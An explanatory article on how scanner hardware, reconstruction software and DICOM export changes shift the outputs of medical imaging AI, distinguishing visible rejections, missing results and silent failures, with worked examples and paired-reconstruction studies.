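# Scanner and image-format changes in medical imaging AI: telling visible rejection from silent failure

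## How a scan reaches an AI model and how a changed scan can fail

Medical imaging AI is software that analyzes an image of a patient, such as a CT scan or a mammogram, and returns a finding, a measurement or the outline of an organ. By December 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 692 AI algorithms, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024).

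Developers train a medical imaging model on images from particular scanners and usually test it on more of the same kind. The hospital that installs the model keeps buying scanners, updating their software and adjusting export settings, while the model stays the same. Input drift is a change over time in the images or image data that reach a model. Acquisition shift is input drift caused by how a hospital makes or exports its images. Case-mix change comes from the patients, who may be older than before or less likely to have the disease. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use "acquisition shift" for a model's move to a new clinic with different scanners and protocols, but it can also occur within a single hospital when a new machine comes into use.

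The effect of a change depends a good deal on where it enters the chain between scanner and report. An example of such a chain is the system that Chatterjee and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania to screen abdominal CT scans for fatty liver, mostly in patients scanned for other reasons. Its model outlines the liver and spleen and calculates the average attenuation of each, which is how strongly the tissue weakens X-rays. Attenuation is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0. The report template's thresholds for fatty liver are a liver attenuation below 40 HU or more than 10 HU below that of the spleen.

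### From the detector to the archive

A CT scanner turns an X-ray tube around the patient, and a detector on the far side measures what gets through from each angle. These measurements are the raw data, which software must reconstruct into a readable image. A new detector can change the scan at this point. Photon-counting detectors, for example, register X-ray photons one at a time, whereas older detectors record their summed energy. In *State of the AI*, an account of how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 in-house algorithms, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note that the new scanners often produce larger image matrices and thinner slices, and that contrast can differ too. The scanner's own reconstruction software suits the new detector, so it passes on these changed images without reporting an error.

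Reconstruction is the computation that turns raw data into images. In the traditional method, filtered back projection, the software convolves the measurements with a high-pass filter to undo blurring and then projects them back into image space, as *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* explains. That filter is the reconstruction kernel, which sets how sharp or smooth the image looks. Iterative reconstruction repeatedly refines the image using a mathematical model. It suppresses noise, but at high strength on low-dose scans it can leave a "waxy" look, according to the review *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI*. Newer scanners use a trained neural network for reconstruction.

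The choice of reconstruction algorithm matters because the same raw data can produce different images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* reconstructed each patient's raw data five ways, all at a slice thickness of 1.5 mm. One version used filtered back projection, one used an iterative method, and three used deep learning with presets named standard, sharper and smoother. A software update that swaps one algorithm for another therefore changes every image, even though the patient, the detector and the dose are the same, and the next step simply receives the new version.

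Some hospitals then add post-processing. *Assessment of image quality and impact of deep learning-based software* describes sending finished head CT scans to a commercial denoising program, separate from the scanner maker's software, which returned an additional series for each scan. When a hospital uses such a program, an imaging study may contain two versions of the same anatomy, and a later step has to choose one.

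The scanner or workstation saves the result as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds pixels and a header, whose labelled fields describe the patient, the device, the settings and how to read the pixels. Under the standard, type 1 fields must have a value, type 2 fields must be present but may be empty, and type 3 fields are optional. In *DICOM PS3.3 2019e* (2019), an edition of the standard published by NEMA, the US electrical manufacturers' association, the field for the kind of equipment is type 1, but Series Description, Protocol Name and Body Part Examined are all type 3. A technologist can therefore rename a series without breaking any rule, and the archive will store it.

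The header is also an unreliable record of reconstruction changes. In the CT module of NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022), the kernel field is an optional label. CISMeF's terminology entry *CT Imaging Reconstruction Protocol Element Convolution Kernel* describes kernel values as "vendor specific and not coded" and lists B30 from Siemens, Standard from GE and FC03 from Toshiba as kernels for soft tissue. In NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026a* (2026), a separate field for the reconstruction algorithm has one defined term for filtered back projection, one for iterative methods and none for deep learning.

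### From the archive to the result

The files go to the picture archive, or PACS. At Pennsylvania, once a technologist marks a study as complete, the archive software checks for two procedure codes for abdominal CT without contrast. It drops redundant series based on a few header fields and sends the rest to a cloud server. A new procedure code would keep a study from leaving the archive.

A routing rule decides which model, if any, gets which series. Mayo Clinic's workflow engine matches header fields against such rules and launches the corresponding job. If a rule requires the description "AXIAL 5MM" and a technologist shortens it to "AX 5", the rule no longer matches and no job starts. One Mayo Clinic model stopped receiving studies in roughly this way. A label can also match a rule when the image is the wrong kind. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pipeline for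 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that the Series Description gave the projection, frontal or side view, in only 12,580 of 22,274 files (56.5%). In 364 of those, relying on the description would have misclassified a side view as frontal.

An input check, which is a rule or model that decides before or at inference whether a study is fit for analysis, can prevent some of these failures. The Pennsylvania check requires an axial series with uniform slice thickness within a set range, and it examines the images themselves to verify that the patient received no contrast agent. Such a check covers only the properties its designers thought to test. This one would reject slices outside the thickness range but accept slices within it that were reconstructed with a sharper kernel.

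Preprocessing turns the accepted files into the array of numbers that the model takes as input. *Integration and Implementation Strategies for AI Algorithm Deployment with Smart Routing Rules* (Erdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical sequence in which one component loads the study, the next selects the series and another stacks its slices into a volume. The paper has co-authors from the router company Laurel Bridge and from NVIDIA. A new compression setting can stop a scan at this stage, because the image library may fail if the header describes compressed pixels as uncompressed.

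A change can also come from the hospital's or developer's software rather than the scanner. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, observed that different PyTorch libraries, which many models run on, processed the same images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now ship each model with ten benchmark exams, and a new site has to reproduce the original predictions before deployment. This is a small replay, a run of stored studies through the processing chain to compare outputs under known conditions.

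The model then computes its answer, a step called inference. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that machine learning models always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate. Their survey covers models with an added option to abstain when a case is ambiguous or unlike the training data. Without that option, a model answers a changed scan like any other. For example, if a patient's liver measured 42 HU on the old scanner and a new detector or energy setting lowers the reading by 3 HU, the template's threshold puts the patient in the fatty-liver group without any error in the calculation.

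Finally, the software puts its result in a DICOM report, often with an overlay for the radiologist to inspect, and sends it to the archive and the reporting system. A network change can disrupt this step too. At Pennsylvania, connection errors delayed batches of finished results.

### Visible rejection, missing result and silent failure

The Pennsylvania counts show how many studies can drop out before the model's accuracy matters. Over 60 days, 3,178 studies were potentially eligible based on their procedure codes. The server received 2,697 of them. The input check rejected 1,706, the model ran on the other 991, and 784 results arrived where radiologists could use them. These are ordinary operating losses, and Chatterjee and colleagues do not attribute them to a scanner change. A scanner change would, however, act through the same steps.

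The 1,706 are visible rejections, in which the system declines a study and leaves an error, a reason code or an "ungradable" result. How visible a rejection is depends on where the reason is recorded. An engineer can find a code by opening the server log, while the radiologist may notice only that the usual numbers are missing. PACS-AI, the platform that Kadoury and colleagues run, shows the reason next to the study in the worklist. It also distinguishes a skip, such as an unsupported view, from a crash, such as missing pixel data or exhausted memory. In their log of 607 jobs for heart-vessel X-ray videos, the platform rejected 92 before inference because the study contained no series of the required kind.

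A missing result occurs when an eligible study never reaches the model, so the radiologist gets neither an answer nor an error message. The 481 studies that never arrived at the Pennsylvania server are missing results, as far as their procedure codes can establish eligibility. Another 207 studies reached the model, but their answers did not come back. These are delivery failures, although they look the same to the radiologist.

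Missing results are neither visible rejections nor silent failures. No component examined the study and declined it, so there is no reason code to look up, and there is no answer that could be wrong. A missing result is easy to misread. The radiologist may suppose that the study was ineligible or that the queue is slow, and if the tool marks only suspicious studies, a missing result looks exactly like a negative one. The remedy also differs, because someone has to count the studies that should have arrived and compare that count with the number that did. Chatterjee and colleagues got their figure of 3,178 from an independent search of the clinical reporting database, and the server's log of received images could not have supplied it.

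In a silent failure, the model accepts the study and returns a plausible but unreliable answer with no warning. Bungert and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Their definition works for a benchmark, where every image has a known true label. A hospital rarely knows the truth for each patient at the time, and many products have no confidence score that anyone looks at. "Unreliable" is therefore a more practical word than "wrong", although an unreliable answer can still be right by luck.

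Once a study has reached the point of acceptance or rejection, there are four possibilities.

| | The model's answer would be reliable | The model's answer would be unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Study accepted** | Usable answer | Silent failure |
| **Study rejected** | Needless rejection | Justified rejection |

The table leaves out missing results because nothing accepted or rejected them. People tend to forget the cell for needless rejection, where the check rejects a study that the AI model would have read well, perhaps because a new scanner writes an unfamiliar model name in the header. Bungert and colleagues call the equivalent error in confidence scores a false alarm.

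Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, give the formal version. They use accurate and misclassified cases in place of reliable and unreliable ones, and define three measures from the four cells. As an invented example, suppose a model would read 900 of 1,000 studies correctly and 100 wrongly. An input check rejects 150 studies, of which the model would have read 60 wrongly and 90 correctly.

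- Nonrejected accuracy is the share of accepted studies that the model reads correctly: 810 of 850, or 95.3%, up from 90% without the check.
- Classification quality is the share of all studies that end in the right cell, either accepted and correct or rejected and wrong: (810 + 60) / 1,000, or 87%.
- Rejection quality compares the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected studies with the same ratio overall: (60/90) / (100/900) = 6.

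The check improved the accuracy of the accepted answers but lowered the share of right decisions from 90% to 87%. Whether it was worthwhile depends on the cost of a rejection. Condessa and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a misclassification and a cost of ρ, between 0 and 1, to a rejection. The total cost is 100 without the check and 40 + 150ρ with it, so the check lowers the total only if ρ is below 0.4. A vendor that quotes accuracy only on accepted studies leaves out the cost of rejections, which falls on the hospital.

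### Technical and algorithmic failures

Mayo Clinic's monitoring team classifies failures differently, as technical or algorithmic. In a technical failure, the software produces no output, for example because a computer runs out of memory or lacks a required package. In an algorithmic failure, the software produces output that may not help with the diagnosis, such as a region of interest in the wrong place. Cook and colleagues describe algorithmic failures as technical successes. An uptime monitor misses them because it records only whether the server responds, how much memory a job takes and whether the job ends with an error. A job that outlines the wrong organ ends with the same success code as one that outlines the right organ. At Pennsylvania, the analysis ran to completion on all 991 studies, which such a monitor would count as complete success, but Chatterjee and colleagues themselves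 warn that successful technical deployment does not guarantee accuracy.

Mayo Clinic sends automated e-mail alerts for technical failures and relies on people to catch other failures. Users file tickets when they find errors, and for three of the segmentation algorithms, the team can compare the model's outline with a specialist's corrected version. Not every algorithmic failure is silent. A badly placed outline is obvious to anyone who opens the overlay, but a risk score alone gives the reader very little to check. Uptime monitors also fail to detect missing results, because a job that never starts can't crash. Counting runs per week can reveal missing results, at least when a whole stream of studies stops.

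### Counting right and wrong answers

An investigator needs a few measures to describe how unreliable a model has become, and they all come from one table of counts. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services with radiologists at finding bleeding inside the skull on CT. The AI services missed 45 bleeds (4.09%) and raised 293 false positives (12.65%), which implies about 1,100 studies with a bleed and 2,316 without. The remaining counts in the table can be found by subtraction.

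| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 1,055 | 293 | 1,348 |
| **AI negative** | 45 | 2,023 | 2,068 |
| **Total** | 1,100 | 2,316 | 3,416 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model marks positive: 1,055 of 1,100, or 95.9%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it marks negative: 2,023 of 2,316, or about 87.3%. The model marks 1,348 of all 3,416 studies positive, or 39.5%. If a screening programme called back everyone with a positive result, 39.5% would be its recall rate, the share of screened people marked for further tests. Machine learning papers, including the one by Selby and colleagues, also use "recall" differently, as a synonym for sensitivity.

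All these figures depend on the decision threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography, the sensitivity of the product Transpara ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 with a threshold of 7 and from 0.77 to 0.88 with a threshold of 9.

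The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ordering. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same when a scanner change makes results worse in practice. If a new scanner raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but at a fixed threshold the recall rate would rise and specificity would fall.

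## Why a scanner change shifts a model's answers: the theory

Defining acquisition shift formally requires separating the patient's anatomy from the image of it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) does this with three quantities. X is the image. Y is what the model should predict, such as whether the patient has cancer. Z is the patient's true anatomy, including any disease, which nobody observes directly. The image measures the anatomy imperfectly, in a way that depends on the scanner, its software and its settings.

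Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), the probability of each possible image given the anatomy:

P_old(X | Z) ≠ P_new(X | Z)

If a woman had a mammogram on two machines on the same morning, her tissue would be the same but the pixels would differ. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) writes this as x = f(z), where a new scanner replaces the function f. The change can affect brightness and noise, and *RadEdit* (2023) also lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and the markings on the image.

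Castro and colleagues define four other shifts, each affecting a different part of the chain from disease to label. The examples here are from breast imaging.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(X \| Z), the image given the anatomy | The clinic replaces its mammography machine |
| Population | P(Z), the mix of anatomies | The programme starts to invite younger women, who tend to have denser breasts |
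| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | The clinic starts to accept women with a lump |
| Manifestation | P(Z \| Y), how the disease alters the anatomy | Tumours of the same type are smaller than before |
| Annotation | P(Y \| X), the label given the image | Radiologists adopt a stricter grading scale |

Case-mix change covers the population and prevalence rows. Which patient-side shifts can occur depends on whether the label comes before or after the image. To determine the order, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image first. Editing the scan would change a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on it, but not a biopsy result, because the disease causes the appearance. Acquisition shift can affect both kinds of task, and it often occurs with another shift. In one of their examples, a team trains a brain tumour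 model on research scans of mostly older patients from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then uses it in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines, where both the images and the patients differ from those in the training data.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues use a coarser division in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y), while covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). The paper counts acquisition shift as covariate shift, and so does *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

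That classification is questionable for a scanner change. In the Pennsylvania fatty-liver example, a reading of 39 HU from the new detector comes from a liver that would have measured 42 on the old machine, above the template's threshold. The same reading now goes with a different diagnosis, so P(Y | X) has changed. Even if the new scanner's noise texture makes the full image a different X, so that P(Y | X) is stable in principle, that stability is little help because the model never saw such images in training. The definition by Castro and colleagues avoids the problem because it includes no condition on P(Y | X).

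### A fixed threshold and a moving score

An invented example shows how acquisition shift can change a model's answers. Suppose the model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 for healthy people and 2.5 for people with cancer. With a decision threshold of 1.5, the model flags 6.7% of healthy people and has a sensitivity of 84%.

Suppose a software update changes the images so that every score rises by 0.6. If the threshold stays fixed, this has the same effect as lowering it to 0.9 with the original scores. An update that subtracts 0.6 has the same effect as raising it to 2.1. The lower rows of the table assume 10,000 screened people, of whom 100 have cancer.

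| | Before the update | Scores rise by 0.6 | Scores fall by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthy people flagged** | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| **Sensitivity** | 84% | 95% | 66% |
| **AUC** | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| **People flagged** | 745 | 1,917 | 243 |
| **Cancers missed** | 16 | 5 | 34 |
| **Flagged people who have cancer** | 11% | 5% | 27% |
| **Correct answers overall** | 93.2% | 81.7% | 97.9% |

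Adding 0.6 to every score does not change the AUC, because the scores stay in the same order. A hospital that rechecked only the AUC after the update would find nothing wrong, even if the number of missed cancers had doubled.

The downward shift is also much harder to notice than the upward one. When scores rise, the list of flagged people more than doubles, and the radiologists who work through it are likely to complain. A fall in scores shortens the list by two thirds, and a larger share of the people on it have cancer. Overall accuracy also improves, because healthy people vastly outnumber the sick and the model raises fewer false alarms. The 18 additional missed cancers are discovered only if another reader spots them or the women are diagnosed later, when few people would suspect a software update as the cause.

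Experiments on real mammograms show a similar pattern. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a model's threshold on images from Hologic scanners so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then ran the model on images from three other manufacturers. AUC largely held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially for all three. The paper has co-authors from Kheiron Medical Technologies.

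They also report Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On IMS Giotto scanners, realigning the scores raised it from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, realignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but left the index almost unchanged, at about 0.60 and 0.64. So Youden's index can also fail to show a shift, because a gain in sensitivity can cancel a loss of specificity. In the invented example, the upward update moves the index only from 0.77 to 0.76.

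The Giotto images came from Hungary and the Hologic images from the UK, so the patients in that comparison differ as well as the scanners. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a simulation in which they sharpened images from the Hologic scanners to imitate an update to the image-processing software. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially. Artificial sharpening only approximates a manufacturer's update, so the Scottish mammograms taken before and after a real upgrade are a better guide to the size of the effect.

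AUC is least useful when an update adds the same amount to every score, which real updates are unlikely to do. If small tumours lose more contrast than large ones, for example, the order of the scores changes and AUC falls as well.

### What the images alone cannot settle

The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to its effect on a model's answers. Many models rescale each image before analysis by subtracting its mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation. For these models, an export setting that adds 100 to every pixel doesn't change the input, even though it changes every pixel value in the file.

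A change too small to see can also shift a model's score substantially, because small changes across many pixels add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of either +0.0006 or −0.0006. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in the direction of its weight, the score rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0006 = 0.6, the same amount as in the threshold example. No radiologist would see the difference. If the same changes had random signs, they would nearly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.0006. A deep network is more complicated, but for small changes to a given image it behaves approximately like a weighted sum. Unlike random noise, a new reconstruction kernel changes edges throughout the image in a consistent way, and a model that detects small bright spots may well depend on edges.

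Even a perfect description of the new images leaves their cause open. Suppose that liver readings at a hospital average 60 HU with a standard deviation of 10, so that 2.3% fall below the fatty-liver threshold of 40. One year the average drops to 57 with the same spread, and 4.5% now fall below 40. There are two possible explanations:

- A new detector lowers every reading by 3 HU. The livers are as healthy as before, and almost half of the patients below the threshold don't belong there.
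- The hospital now sees patients with fattier livers. Every reading is correct, and the model is finding real disease.

The readings have the same distribution in both cases. Castro and colleagues describe the first as a change in P(X | Z) and the second as a change in P(Z), but the hospital observes only X. The two changes can also offset each other. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a student thesis from TU Delft, raises this possibility for input tests in general. If the new detector lowers readings by 3 HU just as the hospital begins to see patients whose livers measure 3 HU higher, the distribution does not change. A test of the inputs then detects no shift, but the template still marks about twice as many livers as it should.

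Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an investigator knows everything about the old images and their labels, and everything about the new images except their labels. Without further assumptions, the investigator can work out a model's accuracy on the new images only if this knowledge determines P(Y | X) for those images, and in general it does not.

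They illustrate the proof with two bell curves. We can use the curves from the threshold example, with the score standing in for the whole image. Suppose half of the old cases were healthy and half had cancer, and the new data are a mixture of 80% from the healthy curve and 20% from the cancer curve. The model is wrong 8.5% of the time if cancer has become rarer and nothing else has changed (label shift), and 11.2% of the time if P(Y | X) has stayed the same (covariate shift). The inputs are identical under both shifts, so no analysis of them can show which error rate is correct. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a related example in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to decide between two ways of classifying the new cases.

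Some algorithms identify the type of shift from unlabelled images by adding assumptions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper on shift identification that their method alone cannot distinguish a population shift from an acquisition shift.

### Why the model's confidence need not drop

A model can remain confident on unfamiliar images. Most classifiers use the softmax function to convert the raw score of each class into a positive number so that the numbers add up to 1, and the largest of them is the confidence. This calculation does not measure how familiar the image is. If a sharper image raises the raw score for cancer, the confidence in a cancer diagnosis rises with it.

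In the threshold example, with equal numbers of healthy and sick people in the validation data, a score of s corresponds to a cancer probability of 1 / (1 + e^(3.125 − 2.5s)). A healthy woman with a score of 1.2 has a probability of 47% and falls below the threshold. After the upward update, her score is 1.8 and her probability is 80%, so the model's answer is now wrong but more confident. The downward update also raises the model's average confidence while causing it to miss more cancers. Most screened people are healthy and already score well below the threshold, so lowering their scores increases the model's confidence that they are healthy.

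A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In their 2023 mammography experiments, Roschewitz and colleagues measured an error of 0.13 on the reference scanner and 0.29 on a new one. Realigning the scores reduced the error on the new scanner to 0.14. A hospital could not have calculated these figures when the new scanner arrived, because they require the true diagnoses.

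Better calibration offers limited help. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the raw class scores by one constant. This can make the model less confident but never changes which class scores highest, so it can't correct a wrong answer. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including grading breast density across different mammography scanners. For single models, calibration on changed images was best when the researchers added a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, but this often worsened calibration on familiar images.

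More elaborate confidence scores have not solved the problem either. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the advanced scores it tested consistently beat plain softmax confidence across medical datasets. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that plain softmax also performed best overall in a broader benchmark. But Bungert and colleagues tested a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks and concluded that none could reliably prevent silent failures.

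Confidence can still help estimate a model's accuracy on new cases, as Garg and colleagues show. Using old, labelled data, their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy. On standard benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays the same after the change, and the researchers state that it must fail for some shifts. It also estimates overall accuracy, which can rise while sensitivity falls, as in the downward example.

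### What an input check would have to measure

An input check that looks for unfamiliar images measures a change in P(X). To catch this kind of silent failure, it would have to measure how far the scores move relative to the threshold when the anatomy stays the same. A single study isn't enough to measure this, because a score of 1.8 is unremarkable on either version of the software and nobody knows what the same patient would have scored before the update.

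A hospital can solve this directly by reconstructing the same raw data with the old and the new software, which holds the anatomy fixed, then running both versions through the model and comparing the scores. The comparison should concentrate on patients near the threshold, because a shift of 0.6 would not change the decision for a patient who scores −1.

Without such pairs, a check has to work with batches and make an assumption about the patients. In the threshold example, the average score of 100 studies has a standard error of about 0.1, so a shift of 0.6 is easy to detect. A rise in cancer alone would cause that shift only if the share of people with cancer went up by 24 percentage points. In a screening programme where about 1% have cancer, such a rise is not credible, and the scanner or its software is the likely cause. In a clinic that has just begun to accept referrals of women with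 symptoms, the rise might be real.

The realignment method of Roschewitz and colleagues assumes that the disease is about as common as before. It stretches or compresses the scores from a new scanner until their distribution matches that of the reference scanner, and about 500 new cases were enough for stable results. If the share of people with cancer in the threshold example really rose from 1% to 5%, realignment would lower the additional high scores as if the scanner had caused them, and sensitivity would fall from 84% to about 77%. The researchers therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They recommend monitoring patient data alongside the images, and they suggest waiting a few days between detection and correction so that a person can look for other causes.

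## Controlled comparisons of scanners, reconstruction and imaging software

Researchers can make paired comparisons by reconstructing the same raw data with old and new software, scanning the same patient twice, or rescanning the same tissue. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that repeat scans make it easier to distinguish technical differences from biological ones.

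Pairing can make a small shift much easier to detect. Suppose an update raises a model's scores by 0.1 on average, and scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1. If a hospital compares 100 patients scored before the update with 100 others scored after it, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, so it can't distinguish a shift of 0.1 from chance. If it scores the same 100 patients with and without the update, the uncertainty comes only from how much the change varies between patients. If that change has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the shift is easy to detect.

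Some comparisons control for more than others. Two reconstructions of the same raw data differ only in the software. A patient scanned twice may breathe differently or lie in a slightly different position, so some of the change would appear even on the same machine. Phantoms, which are test objects that imitate the body, avoid this problem and can also show which machine is more accurate. AlArab, McIntosh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of quantitative lung measures*, scanned foam of certified density and artificial airways of several diameters on a photon-counting and a conventional CT scanner at matched dose. For a similar comparison, Mei, Roshkovan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a CZT-based photon-counting detector CT prototype*, 3D-printed six lung phantoms, including the lesions, from patients' CT data. That paper has co-authors from the scanner maker Canon.

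### Two kernels from the same raw data

In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) ran a publicly available lung-nodule detector on pairs of chest CT images from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study. Both images in each pair came from the same raw data, reconstructed once with a soft kernel (B30f) and once with a very sharp one (B80f). The detector draws a box around each suspected nodule, which gives a diameter, and assigns a confidence score.

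The detector found 155 nodules in both versions. Their measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, ignoring direction. For eight of them (5.2%), switching kernels moved the diameter across 6 or 8 mm, the sizes at which the Fleischner Society's guidelines change the recommended follow-up. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 3% to 10%, even if we treat nodules in the same patient as independent.

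The crossings occurred mainly in nodules near the thresholds. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category, compared with 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm and none above 10 mm. For this set, Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, the paper's figure for noise between repeat scans over time. The average kernel effect is smaller than that, so for most nodules it would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between scans.

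Confidence did not change systematically between the kernels (p = 0.22), so a monitor that tracked only confidence would probably have missed the change in diameters. This evidence is limited because the comparison includes only the 155 nodules that the detector found with both kernels, and excludes any that it found with just one. The statistical test also mainly detects shifts in one direction, so it can miss a change that raises some scores and lowers others.

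The 5.2% does not translate directly into changed care, because the Fleischner guidelines are meant for nodules found by chance, not for screening patients like those in the trial. The comparison also does not establish which diameter is closer to the truth. The two kernels differ greatly, and a software update would rarely replace one with the other. But many hospitals save both a soft and a sharp series of the same chest, and a routing rule that selected the wrong one would cause this change. Soliman's paper is a preprint that covers one detector and mostly solid nodules, so it can't show how often a commercial product would behave the same way.

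A further analysis paired soft and sharp images of 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. The sharper kernel moved the detector's internal features in nearly the same direction for all four makes, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. A kernel test on one make may therefore be informative about another. However, Soliman calls the finding preliminary, and it concerns the detector's internal features rather than its diameter measurements.

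### Whether the header records the change

Soliman also argues that DICOM headers do not reveal such changes, because reconstructions that affect a model differently can have the same kernel label. The evidence comes from a CT phantom that the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, an imaging-standards group, reconstructed with filtered back projection and with an iterative method. These reconstructions all have the label "STANDARD". The patient images, however, have different kernel labels, B30f and B80f, so a simple rule that reads the kernel field could separate them.

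Soliman reports no nodule measurements on the phantom, so it is unknown whether the change that was not reflected in the kernel field affected the model. The other change did alter the model's measurements, but it is labelled in the header. The paper therefore has no example of a change that altered the measurements without being reflected in the kernel field, and its conclusion that the effects "are not recoverable from DICOM metadata alone" goes further than the data.

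The phantom images support the narrower conclusion that a scanner can switch to iterative reconstruction without changing the name in the kernel field. Four simple measures of noise and sharpness in the pixels still separated the versions of the phantom images almost perfectly. The newer DICOM field for the reconstruction algorithm could also separate them if the scanner fills it in.

### Simulated changes in dose and slice thickness

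Researchers also simulate changes, because real pairs exist only for changes that someone has already made. In the same paper, Soliman altered one property at a time in about 180 cases from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CTs. Adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose reduced the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters. A simulated kernel change altered the diameters but not the confidence. The detector still rarely missed a nodule outright.

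The simulations did not match the size of the real effects. The simulated kernel change moved diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change, but it moved the pixel measure of fine texture only about one-eighth as far. A hospital that relied on this simulation would overestimate the change in the measurements and underestimate the change in the images.

An earlier pilot, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026), tested the same detector on 21 scans with 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and counted the missed nodules directly.

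| Simulated condition | Nodules found, of 126 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Original scan** | 57 | 45.2% |
| **Half the dose** | 53 | 42.1% |
| **A quarter of the dose** | 52 | 41.3% |
| **3 mm slices** | 52 | 41.3% |
| **5 mm slices** | 33 | 26.2% |

The detector lost only four or five nodules to noise but 24 to the thickest slices. The added noise averages zero, so it largely cancels over a nodule. A thick slice mixes the nodule with the lung around it, which makes the nodule look much fainter. For example, if a 3 mm nodule at 0 HU lies in lung tissue at −850 HU, a 5 mm slice centred on it averages 3 mm of nodule and 2 mm of lung, giving about −340 HU.

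The detector missed more than half of the nodules even on the original scans, so it poorly represents a clinical product. Real low-dose scans also have a noise texture that simple added noise does not reproduce. Still, an input check on slice thickness, like the one at Pennsylvania, would turn this silent failure into a visible rejection.

### Photon-counting CT of the heart

Buying a photon-counting scanner can change both the detector and the reconstruction at once. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI tools that measure plaque in the heart's arteries, treats these scanners as a source of acquisition shift and separates the effect of the detector from that of the reconstruction. It uses the CAD-RADS category, which grades how severely an artery has narrowed, as the outcome.

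Among scans from photon-counting machines, switching from standard to ultra-high-resolution reconstruction moved 54.4% of patients to a lower category of narrowing. The detector type was the same, so this is an effect of reconstruction. In a separate comparison of photon-counting and conventional CT in the same 49 patients, 49.0% moved to a lower category. The review reports these as changes in measured narrowing, not as errors of a particular AI product. If a model estimates narrowing from the images, its estimates could change in the same way, but someone would have to test that.

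The new measurements also appear to be more accurate. On test objects with known narrowing, the average error was 2.3% with ultra-high resolution and 10.1% with standard resolution. A likely reason is that calcium, which is very bright on CT, blurs into the vessel and makes the opening look narrower than it is, and a sharper image reduces this blurring. In 12 of the patients, the ultra-high-resolution measurements also agreed better with catheter angiography, an X-ray examination with contrast injected into the arteries.

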